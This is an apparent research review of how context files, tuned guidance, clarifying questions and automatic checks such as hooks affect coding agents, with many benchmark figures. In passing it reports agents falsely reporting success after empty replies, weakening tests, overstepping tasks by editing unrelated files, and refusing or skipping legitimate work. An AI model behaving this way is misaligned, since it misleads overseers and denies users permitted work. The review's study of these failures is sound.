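Researchers have also used programs to rewrite an agent's instructions by testing changes and keeping those that seem to help. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, did this for twelve open-source Python projects. Each project started with a guidance file of generic advice and a summary of the project's structure. A language model invented ten bug-fixing tasks for the project, attempted each one, judged the attempts and patched the file to address their shortcomings. It repeated this for three to five rounds. The same model, the fairly small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, later served as the coding agent, guided by the finished file.

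They tested the files on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues that an agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. Over four trials, agents fixed an average of 25.5% of the issues with no guidance, 28.3% with the starting file and 33.0% with the tuned file. With the tuned file, agents produced a patch that the tests could evaluate 14.5 percentage points more often than with no guidance. About 59% of such patches were correct, with or without guidance. Shepard and Albrecht conclude that the guidance helped agents reach the right file but did not improve their changes.

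The gain could come from wording or from added facts, so what the tuning added matters. Shepard and Albrecht sorted the 104 new lines into three groups:

- 47% were procedural, such as "Document the failing test name before fixing".
- 30% were structural, such as "Trace through subclasses.py for inheritance".
- 23% set standards for the output, such as "Show actual test output, not fabricated summaries".

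The structural lines are facts about the project. Someone who didn't know the project could have written the other two examples, so the tuning did more than add context. But those lines are new instructions, not better phrasings of old ones, and the tuned files were 63% longer on average. The counts don't show which lines produced the gain, and the structural 30% could account for all of it. Shepard and Albrecht acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of content from that of length. Isolating the effect of phrasing would take a controlled comparison with the content held constant.

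In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result for wording. They let an agent edit a whole harness, including its system prompt, tools, long-term memory and middleware (the code that manages context and recovers from errors). Ten rounds of edits raised GPT-5.4's success on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. When they tested the edited parts separately, the tools, the middleware and the memory each improved on the original harness, but the new system prompt alone made results worse. ACE, a rival method that only writes a playbook of advice for the agent to read, scored 68.9%.

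Lin and colleagues ran the tuning process only once and used the same 89 tasks for editing and scoring. The gain amounts to six or seven of those tasks, and ACE's shortfall to less than one. On SWE-bench Verified, the edited harness scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the original. Benchmarks like these also give every agent the same task description, written by someone else, so the experiment couldn't show the main benefit that advocates of careful wording expect, which is settling what a particular user wants.

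*FEM-Bench* (2025) offers the most direct evidence on whether optimised prompts work through their content. Its tasks ask models to write code for the finite element method, a numerical way of simulating physical systems. The researchers optimised prompts with GEPA, a program that repeatedly revises them in light of a model's comments on earlier attempts. With light and medium budgets, the optimised prompts did not consistently improve Gemini 3 Pro's results over having no system prompt. Meaningful gains appeared only when the prompts included substantial knowledge of the field. This is what one would expect if optimised prompts helped mainly through their content, although the knowledge they supplied was about a field rather than a particular project, and writing a piece of scientific code is a much narrower job than working in a repository.

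Other optimisers change several things at once, which makes gains harder to attribute. *Skill Issues* (2026) tunes CLAUDE.md and skills together. In *EnvOpt* (2026), an optimising agent can add whatever it builds to a repository, including a CLAUDE.md file, and then rerun Claude Code on real bugs to check the results and cost.

### Asking instead of guessing

Users can't clarify an ambiguity they haven't noticed, but an agent might notice it and ask. Shihipar recommends having Claude interview the user one question at a time, prioritizing questions whose answers would change the architecture.

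It is hard to get an agent to ask the right number of questions. A sample prompt in the GPT-5 guide tells the agent never to ask the user to confirm an assumption, but to pick the most reasonable one, act on it and record it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises telling the model when to ask about an important ambiguity. GPT-6 Astra asks more readily than earlier models, so OpenAI supplies prompts to make it ask less often. One tells the agent to finish all the work it already has permission to do before asking, so the user has something concrete to approve.

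According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs and asks about differences in how they behave, which produces many unnecessary questions. CONTRA generates programs under alternative answers to a possible question and checks whether they behave differently. In the API project, asking whether to include the admin routes is worthwhile because the answer changes which requests the API refuses, whereas the name of an internal variable doesn't affect behavior. On ClarifyCodeBench, CONTRA balanced missed and needless questions better than the other methods compared, with agents built on four different models.

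*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) examines what agents work out before they write code. Some of its results count against the wording view, because all three agents tested captured intent and scope most reliably and did worse on matters closer to the code. Claude Code captured 54.2% of the expected points about code structure, and Codex captured 42.0% of those and 41.9% of the points about what the data means. The gap may partly reflect the material, since people who file an issue usually explain what they want fixed. The agents' plans give the wording view more support. Claude Code's plans covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to make a change, but only 41.6% of those about constraints and how to validate the result, which a careful instruction can state.

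Researchers often create the ambiguity themselves. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear problems in vaguer language, for instance by replacing a technical term with "special number". In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent questions a simulated client that has the complete requirements, and a second model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. The agent then builds the software, and the researchers score its understanding of the requirements separately from its code. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) also has agents build whole projects, where a missing requirement can affect the architecture as well as a single function.

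A simulated client with complete requirements always has an answer, but a real developer asked about the admin routes may never have thought about them and will have to decide on the spot or ask someone else.

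## The case for fewer instructions and automatic checks

Suppose the API team supplies every relevant fact and words every rule carefully. AGENTS.md names `throttle.py`, and the line about customer keys has only one reasonable reading. If agents follow that line 98% of the time and make fifty changes a week that involve it, they will still break it about once a week, and a reviewer will have to catch the mistake.

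Some developers would keep instructions short and use programs to enforce any rule that must always hold, instead of adding to the instructions or rewording them. In their view, a model may fail to follow any instruction, even one that supplies a fact or is carefully worded, and each added instruction makes the model a little less likely to follow the others.

### Advice and enforcement

The agent makers agree that written instructions are not enough to enforce a strict rule. Anthropic writes that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. Claude usually obeys a written ban, but it can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted instructions. Anthropic recommends hooks and permission settings instead. An administrator can install some of these so that individual users cannot override them.

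A hook is usually a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the session. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the harness can pass each proposed action to a team's script before carrying it out. If the script ends with exit code 2, the harness cancels the action and gives the model the script's error message so it can try something else. Enforcement doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, and the script adds nothing to the context window unless it returns text.

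For example, web servers usually send the status code 429 to a client that has made too many requests. The API team could write a script that rejects any edit adding 429 to a file other than `throttle.py`. An agent that began writing a second rate limiter would then get an error naming the right module.

### Does more text weaken each instruction?

Extra text could be harmful in two ways. A long input can make each part harder for a model to use, and giving a model many instructions at once can make it less likely to follow each one, even if they are all short.

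Researchers first studied the effect of input length, and *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews their results. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used a passage best when it was at the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle. A later test, NoLiMa, removed the shared words that let a model match a question to its answer. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of its 13 models scored less than half what they had on short inputs. Those models are long out of date.

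Newer models can handle much longer inputs, but they still have limits. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 about an invented universe described in up to 512,000 tokens. The models recalled facts almost perfectly up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, after which accuracy fell sharply. They never made up a missing fact, but they often refused to answer near their limits.

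Models probably find a long context harder to use for programming than for recalling a fact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a model may find one fact in 128,000 tokens yet handle far less text when a change depends on relationships among several files. It cites LongCodeU, a 2025 test in which nine models got substantially worse at understanding code beyond 32,000 tokens, despite advertised windows of 128,000 to a million. *CORVUS* (2026) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that performance can fall as the input gets longer, even when the model retrieves everything it needs.

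This evidence supports starting a fresh session for each task, which Anthropic also recommends, more than it supports a short context file. Most of a long session is code and command output, so cutting AGENTS.md from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 hardly changes a session of 100,000.

Context length may not be the main reason that agents do worse on long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents that kept their ordinary history with agents that had a truncated one. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the ordinary history and by about 0.50 with the truncated one. Truncation made the decline steeper, presumably because it removed information that later steps depended on. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested agents on coding tasks that required chains of dependent repairs, and found that they did worse on longer chains even when context lengths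 were similar.

### How many rules can a model follow at once?

The number of instructions matters more directly for context files. Kutomanov tested how many very simple rules a model could follow at once, each an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. In IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov reviews, models had to include 500 required words in a business report, and even the best of 20 models included only 68% of them.

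Eliav's other experiment is a newer measurement. Five models each wrote responses that had to follow 10 to 160 rules, such as word counts, forbidden words and exact opening phrases. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed all of them. This held in all four formats Eliav tried, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message.

The rate of perfect compliance can collapse to zero even if a model follows most of its rules most of the time. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per rule, it would follow all of ten rules about 60% of the time and all of 80 rules less than 2% of the time. But the collapse does show that a team can't expect perfect compliance with a long list, even if the model seems to follow each rule reliably when tested on it alone.

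These experiments also apply every rule to one piece of writing. In a coding session, most lines of AGENTS.md are irrelevant to the current step, so 80 lines about different parts of a project may be easier to follow than 80 constraints on one paragraph. The length of the session may reduce compliance more than the number of rules does. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov also describes, models had to follow constraints over 50 turns of conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several.

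The companies' own experience supports this, though they don't report controlled comparisons. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI first tried one big AGENTS.md and found that it crowded out the task and the code. When the file marked everything as important, the agents fell back on copying nearby patterns. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file and says that agents follow longer files less reliably. In transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually handled such conflicts, but like GPT-5 it needed extra reasoning to do so.

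### Turning a written rule into a check

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automated the step from advice to enforcement. ContextCov reads a context file and produces a program for each rule it can extract, in four steps:

1. It splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense alone.
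3. Another call to a model sorts the instructions by what a check would need to inspect, such as a command, the source code or the dependencies between modules.
4. A coding agent writes the check and tries it on the repository.

ContextCov's checks vary with the type of rule. It enforces a ban on `npm run compile` with a small program that intercepts each `npm` command and refuses the forbidden one. For a rule about code style, it parses the source and searches for the banned pattern. For a rule that one layer must not import from another, it builds a graph of the project's imports and looks for a forbidden connection.

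Sharma tested this on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The projects' issues predate context files, so Sharma had a model write an AGENTS.md for each project from its documentation and configuration. One group of agents received only the file. A second also got up to five rounds of comments from another model that reviewed their patches, and a third got up to five rounds of feedback from the checks.

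| What the agent received | Patches with no violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| AGENTS.md and a model's comments | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| AGENTS.md and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement, because the agents with a model reviewer had just as many and did worse than agents with no feedback. Agents with the checks also solved 13 more tasks than agents with only the file, so the checks didn't interfere with the work.

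The compliance figures need more caution because Sharma scored every patch with the same checks that had guided the third group. The 88.3% figure is therefore the share of patches that satisfied the checks, which is not quite the share that followed the rules. Human annotators examined a sample of the violations that the checks reported in the projects' existing code, and judged 82.8% to be real and the rest to be false alarms. The checks also raised the average run time from 328 seconds to 422.

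### Changing the tools, and loading fewer rules

A team can also restrict what the agent is able to do. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often agents overstepped a task, for instance by editing unrelated files or changing the environment. The paper's remedy combined written guidelines with purpose-built tools, such as one that can modify only a single function. A separate model chose the guidelines and tools for each task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, misbehaviour fell by 52% in one agent framework and 32% in another.

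The guidelines, which Do and colleagues call "permission rules", are text in the prompt and don't enforce any permissions. On their own, they slightly raised average misbehaviour in one framework and slightly lowered it in the other. The tools alone reduced it in both, but in the framework with the smaller improvement, agents could still change files through the ordinary editor or the shell, so the new tools made mistakes less likely but didn't rule them out.

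Written rules can have a large effect, however, if they are in an agent's context when they apply. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) condenses 461 recorded failures into 15 conditional rules. Each specifies when it applies, what not to do, when an exception holds and what to do instead. For example, if a test fails because of a bug in the source code, the agent must not weaken the test unless its task is to correct that test. AgentGuard loads only the rules for the kind of action the agent is about to take, and it doesn't block any actions.

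Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, running each task three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained a step, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, meant to provoke bad behaviour. With the rules, the share of runs with an abnormal action fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that went entirely right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But in 19.3% of runs with the rules, the agent refused or skipped legitimate work, which it never did without them.

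This is evidence that written rules are worth using. But more than a quarter of the guarded runs still went wrong, which is why some people want enforcement. Dai and Wang didn't test an agent that saw all 15 rules at once, so the result can't show how much selective loading contributed.

### Rules that outlived their failures

A team that adds a rule after every mistake rarely has as good an occasion to remove one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, followed this process for six weeks in a personal repository of notes and small scripts for job applications, language study and administration. Three agent tools edited the repository daily, and every repeatable failure had to lead to a written rule or an automatic check.

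AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, until Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check that limited its size. Rules then moved into other files. Total rule text peaked at 17,366 words, fell by about a third after a manual clean-up and started growing again. It's unclear whether the growth did any harm, because a factorial experiment that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites found no significant effect of context-file length on compliance.

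Of the 118 failures in the records, the largest group was 48 cases of stale documentation, such as an outdated count of skills. That share depends heavily on how thorough the search was, because two audits on one day found 35 of the 48. Without that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures. But after each new check, a form of staleness that it didn't cover appeared within one to nine days.

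To find out which fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures in copies of the repository and ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with each fix and three times without it.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old skill counts in the documentation | Check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
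| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a Git command | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Three of the four failures that the agent had a chance to repeat didn't recur, with or without their fixes. Only one of those cases, the reversed decision, tests whether a written rule had become unnecessary. A written ban on em-dashes stayed in place throughout, and the agent never tried the dangerous Git command, so the hook had nothing to block. The original failures also involved other models, so a change of model, rather than progress, could explain some of the difference.

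The last row shows a written rule having an unintended effect. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The copied repository contained old deadlines that looked close on the computer's clock, so Sonnet 5.5 declined to make an estimate in all six runs. The older Sonnet 4.5 did make estimates, and it overestimated in two of three runs with the rule against overestimating and in two of three without it.

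The study ran each condition only three times, so it can't establish much about any particular rule. Its method is more useful than its results, because a team could afford to repeat the test whenever it changes models and delete rules that no longer make a difference. Together, the 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Anthropic offers a cheaper but less direct method, a command that searches instruction files for rules written for older models.

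### Guidelines that no program can check

Many design guidelines require judgement. A program can detect the number 429 in the wrong file, but it can't decide whether an interface is simple enough or whether two modules share a responsibility. Of the 788 checks that ContextCov produced, 93 (12%) needed a model to judge the code. That share probably understates how often guidelines require judgement, because Sharma's context files drew partly on the projects' existing linter settings, which contain only rules that a program can check.

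One reply is to have a model do the checking. Codex can apply a repository's own rules during code review, and *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) suggests using this for rules such as keeping customer data out of logs. Claude Code can ask a model for a yes-or-no decision before an action runs. The review then happens every time, without the coding agent having to remember it, but the verdict is still a model's interpretation of text. In Sharma's experiment, comments from a model made compliance worse. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

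A better reply is to split the guideline. The API team can enforce the use of `throttle.py` with a script and leave the choice of a sensible limit to a human reviewer. The reviewer then has less to check, but the choice of limit may well be the most important part of the guideline.

### Passing a check without serving its purpose

A check tests for something that usually accompanies a violation, so an agent can break the rule and still pass. The script that looks for 429 would miss a second limiter that refused requests with 503 instead. An agent might choose 503 without trying to evade the check, since it is a reasonable code for an overloaded service. The script would also block a route that correctly passes on a 429 from the payment provider.

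ContextCov is designed to accept overly broad checks. If a file says "Use pnpm", it blocks three other package managers everywhere, even if the author only meant one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can correct an excessive check, whereas an unnoticed violation stays in the code. The author can also read the generated check to see exactly how the tool interpreted the rule, which a sentence in AGENTS.md doesn't show. That is a good reason to write a check even for a rule the team isn't ready to enforce. But when an agent works overnight, nobody is there to correct the check, and a wrong block could stop the agent from doing what its user wanted.

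A hook attached to Claude Code's editing tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file with a shell command. Anthropic therefore suggests scanning all the files at the end of each turn when a check must cover every change. This scan runs after the changes are made, so it can require corrections but can't prevent the changes.

### Upkeep

Checks are programs that somebody has to write and maintain. Böckeler remarked that the harness Lopopolo's team built over five months sounded like much more work than maintaining a set of Markdown rules. Agents can write many of the checks, but a person still has to decide whether each one enforces what the team meant.

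Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's checks went wrong in several ways. A hook that blocked dangerous commands also rejected a harmless edit that quoted one, and it missed `git reset --hard` when an agent put another option before `reset`. A background program meant to keep files current changed them while agents were working, which caused conflicts. Such mistakes can be hard to notice. In Claude Code, exit code 2 blocks an action, but if a script crashes with most other error codes, the action goes ahead.

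However, a check that is no longer needed does less harm than an unnecessary paragraph of instructions, because it takes up no context and doesn't distract the model. It may do no harm until it blocks a legitimate change. A check that has become too narrow is worse, because it lets through changes that break the rule, and a team that relies on it may have stopped looking for them.

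## Do agents fail because they lack project information?

The case for supplying project information depends on the claim that agents often fail because they lack facts about the project. One way to test this claim is to have an agent attempt the same task with and without the project's context file. If the claim is true and maintainers write down the right facts, agents should solve more tasks with the file.

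### The same tasks with and without a context file

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran this test with four coding agents. The projects in popular benchmarks have no context files written by developers, so they built CTXBench, a set of 138 bug-fix and feature tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that do. Each agent attempted each task once with no context file, once with a file generated by the agent's own set-up command, and once with the developers' file. The agents also attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, drawn from 11 popular Python projects, with no file and with a generated one.

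| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CTXBench, no file | CTXBench, generated file | CTXBench, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

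On average, generated files lowered task success by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on CTXBench, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so a single p-value just under 0.05 is weaker evidence.

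These results don't rule out a modest effect. The p-value for the developers' files against no file was 0.21, which implies a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of six points. Most of the average gain came from the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-Coder, and Claude Code did slightly worse with the developers' file than with none.

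In the abstract of their paper's first version, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that context files "generally reduce task success rates". The revised paper reports no significant effect in either direction, but the original abstract is still widely quoted and remains on their laboratory's website.

Generated context files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by nearly as much. With a context file, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 also used about 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, which Gloaguen and colleagues take as a sign that the extra instructions made the tasks harder.

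Context files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took before it first opened a file that the real fix had changed. This was true even though many context files include an overview of the codebase, which ought to help an agent find the right code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer with a context file, because it ran several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put the text in its context window.

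But the agents did act on what they read. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Projects whose files mention a tool are presumably the ones that use it, which would exaggerate the gap, but agents also used such tools more when the same project's file was present than when it was absent. So ignoring the files doesn't explain why the agents' success rates stayed flat.

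More likely, the files mostly repeated what the agents could find anyway. When the researchers deleted each project's other documentation and example code, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three configurations tested, and did better than the developers' files. The gain is small, but it fits developers' reports of improvement after adding a context file, since many small projects have almost no documentation.

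Gloaguen and colleagues also tried several ways to improve the generated files. Stronger models did not consistently write better files, and neither Codex's nor Claude Code's prompt for generating them outperformed the other. The agents' success didn't depend on a file's length, and removing the overview, the tooling advice or the testing advice didn't significantly affect it.

### Missing skill or missing knowledge?

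In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, the independent researcher Prakhar Khatri investigated why context files make so little difference. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times with no context file, three times with the full file in its prompt, and three times with a folder of wiki pages it could choose to open, for a total of 288 scored runs.

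| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The full file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The largest difference for Claude Code is one run out of 45, and the largest for Codex is three out of 51. For two of the projects, the wiki was 10 to 18 times as long as the context file, so agents with the wiki had much more information, but they did no better.

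Khatri then examined near misses, in which the agent's code failed only one to four of the hidden tests. In one, the agent built a whole new compiler optimisation step but introduced a bug. In another, the agent wrote code that retried after a failure, when the task called for refreshing a login token ahead of time. Khatri concluded that the agents lacked implementation skill and that no fact in a context file would have prevented these failures. Khatri also had both agents repeat two of the near misses under all three conditions, for another 36 runs. Neither agent did better with the context file or the wiki than without. Claude Code solved the token task in two of three attempts with no file, one of three with the full file and none with the wiki.

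The token task shows why this diagnosis is open to dispute. An agent that had read the sentence "Refresh the token before it expires" would probably have chosen the right design. The agent hadn't been told of a decision about this change, which a maintainer would normally put in the task description and not in AGENTS.md. Khatri's evidence does show that general-purpose context files rarely contain what a particular task needs. But to show that an agent lacked skill, an experimenter would have to supply the missing sentence and see the agent fail anyway. The compiler bug is a better example of missing skill, because it's hard to think of any fact about the project that would have prevented it.

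The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. In Khatri's simulations, an experiment with 17 tasks detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Running each task more often would help much less than adding tasks, because an agent solved most of these tasks either every time or never, and such tasks can't show whether a file makes a difference.

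A side experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues suggests that agents may lack information about the task more than about the project. To validate their benchmark, they had a model rewrite SWE-bench's issue descriptions in the fuller format they had used for CTXBench. With no context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains are several times larger than the average effect of any context file in the study.

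These improvements should not be credited to wording alone. The rewriting process gave the model the correct patch and told it not to reveal the solution, but also asked for a precise specification of any new feature. The new descriptions therefore probably had clearer sentences and also added facts, as the words "public routes only" did in the rate-limiting request.

### Why one study found savings

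Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files make agents more efficient in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They took 124 small pull requests from 10 projects and restored each project to its state just before the change. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, then made each change with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens (the text the model writes) fell 16.6%.

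They didn't score whether the code was correct. They inspected the results for 50 tasks by hand to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt, so the savings probably don't come from runs in which it gave up. But a faster run could still have produced worse code.

Lulla and colleagues' savings seem to contradict the 20% cost increase that Gloaguen and colleagues found, especially as both teams used Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. The savings were in time and output tokens, while the median number of input tokens rose by 3%. The average token savings also came mostly from a few runs that used a very large number of tokens. Lulla and colleagues' tasks were small, with at most 100 changed lines in five files, and they kept only context files that covered conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project.

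Khatri suggests that the studies may have used tasks that were informative for different agents. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for only one agent, meaning that it solved the task only some of the time. A file can most easily change the outcome of a borderline task, so tasks that can show a file's effect on one agent may be useless for testing another. This is a good reason to choose test tasks separately for each agent, but it doesn't explain the studies' disagreement well. Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success, and three of the four agents in the revised version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* didn't use a Claude model.

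The contents of the files probably matter more. The context file for one of Khatri's projects warns that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without any context, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the wiki. Its average running time fell by about 24%. Khatri noticed this pattern afterwards, in only five tasks, and Codex's running time didn't change, so it's only suggestive. In contrast, when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing advice from generated files, GPT-5.2's average cost on CTXBench fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success. Context files may therefore make agents cheaper or more expensive to run, depending on whether they discourage or encourage testing.

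### Facts that are missing from the code

In most of these experiments, the agent could read the code and much of the documentation even without a context file. A stronger test of whether agents fail because they lack information would use facts that appear in neither the code nor the model's training data.

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, built three small programs with this property. One uses a list of rules to decide whether to grant a user access. The existing code takes the first rule that matches, but the intended behaviour is to go by priority, with "deny" beating "allow" when priorities are equal. Only a written description mentioned the intended behaviour. They asked a weak model, Gemini Flash-Lite, to add a function that applied it. The model failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. The same happened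 with the other two programs. A description that merely restated code the model could read made no difference.

The result was almost guaranteed, since an agent can't follow a rule that exists only in a document it hasn't seen. In a more informative follow-up, the researchers had OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, document the access program. OpenWiki correctly reported that the program processed rules in the order it received them, but the task required the opposite, and the model then failed all four attempts. A tool that works only from the code can describe what the code does but not what its developers meant it to do. That may help explain why the developers' files did better than the generated ones in CTXBench.

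Arman and Molybog found a similar boundary with real issues. When they hid the file that needed fixing, a good description of it raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could read the file, the advantage disappeared. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 tasks when given only the issue, 30 with added notes from related past tasks and 29 with a short description of the file. In a smaller test on 15 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine with only the issue and four with a full-length description. The researchers think that long descriptions of readable code make an agent more likely to rewrite a whole file when a small patch would do.

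#### Libraries that changed after training

New software libraries provide a more natural test, because a model can't have learned about features that didn't exist when it was trained. Vercel's experiment used such features, and an index of the documentation raised the pass rate from 53% to 100%. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* extends the experiment to 12 combinations of agent and model, tested in March 2026 on 21 tasks. With the bundled documentation, each combination passed two to seven more tasks, and the average pass rate rose from about 64% to 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%.

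These effects are much larger than any that a context file produced in CTXBench, but the company that develops Next.js and ships its documentation also chose the tasks. It describes the higher figures as including "additional evals that passed" with documentation. If it reran only the tasks that an agent had failed, some of the improvement could come from a second try.

The advantage may also shrink as newer models learn about the features. In Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which covers a competing framework, eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, solve 97% to 100% of the tasks. Nuxt doesn't compare runs with and without documentation, but these scores leave hardly any room for improvement.

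*Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents that write code to operate business services such as calendars and file storage. Giving them relevant documentation raised the overall pass rate by 7.0 points. It seemed to help most when it described something new, such as an interface that the storage company Box released in July 2025, after most of the tested models were trained. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older Box interface, got empty replies and reported success. With documentation, it checked that the content was there. But on the calendar tasks, documentation lowered the same model's pass rate by 11.9 points, so accurate documentation can do harm when a model probably knows the interface already.

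#### Specialised rules and unwritten conventions

*SWE-Bench 5G* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of supplying information about a specialised field. Software for 5G phone networks has to follow hundreds of public technical specifications, and a fix can depend on a detail such as whether a message may leave out a certain field. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 50 bugs with and without a summary of the relevant specification, averaging 350 tokens. The summaries raised its success rate from 24% to 30%. All of the gain came from the 20 bugs that depended on a specification, while the other 30 needed only ordinary defensive programming. We would expect this if missing facts caused only certain failures, but the gain amounts to just three bugs, so a repeat of the experiment could easily give a different result.

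The most impressive result comes from unwritten conventions. *PRAXIS* uses a benchmark of functions from 25 specialised projects, on which an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 solved only 19.1% of the tasks. Giving the agent the source code of everything the correct solution relied on raised this to about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code helped very little.

The researchers then had the agent practise. They removed the body of an existing function, asked the agent to rewrite it, and compared the behaviour of the two versions. When the behaviour differed, the agent tried again and then wrote down what it had got wrong. A note might record that a project puts a search query into a template before encoding it, so documents have to go through the same template. On later tasks, whenever the agent opened related code, the harness showed it the relevant notes.

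With these notes, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 32.1% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 went from 16.0% to 42.8%. DeepSeek solved 27.5% with notes extracted from the source code without any practice. This is better evidence that agents lack project information than any test of ordinary context files, because the agents had full access to the code throughout and still lacked something that a written note could provide. However, Qwen3.6-Plus improved only from 26.0% to 27.5%, and GPT-5.5's 27-point gain may not be typical, since it oddly started behind both of the other models.

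#### When the facts are not enough

*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to the direct test of skill that Khatri's study lacked. The researchers gave models tasks that required unfamiliar libraries, along with a correct description of every function needed. On one of the two libraries, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 35.9% to 44.2%. Most attempts still failed, and the researchers found that the models usually had the right information but misused it. In one example, a smaller model called a function with one argument even though its prompt listed three.

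That is a lack of skill in the strict sense. But these are old models, and they wrote their code in one go without running it. A coding agent would have run the program, seen an error about missing arguments and probably fixed the call. The results show that a model can have a fact and still fail to use it correctly, but they probably exaggerate how often current agents do this.

### General advice is a different matter

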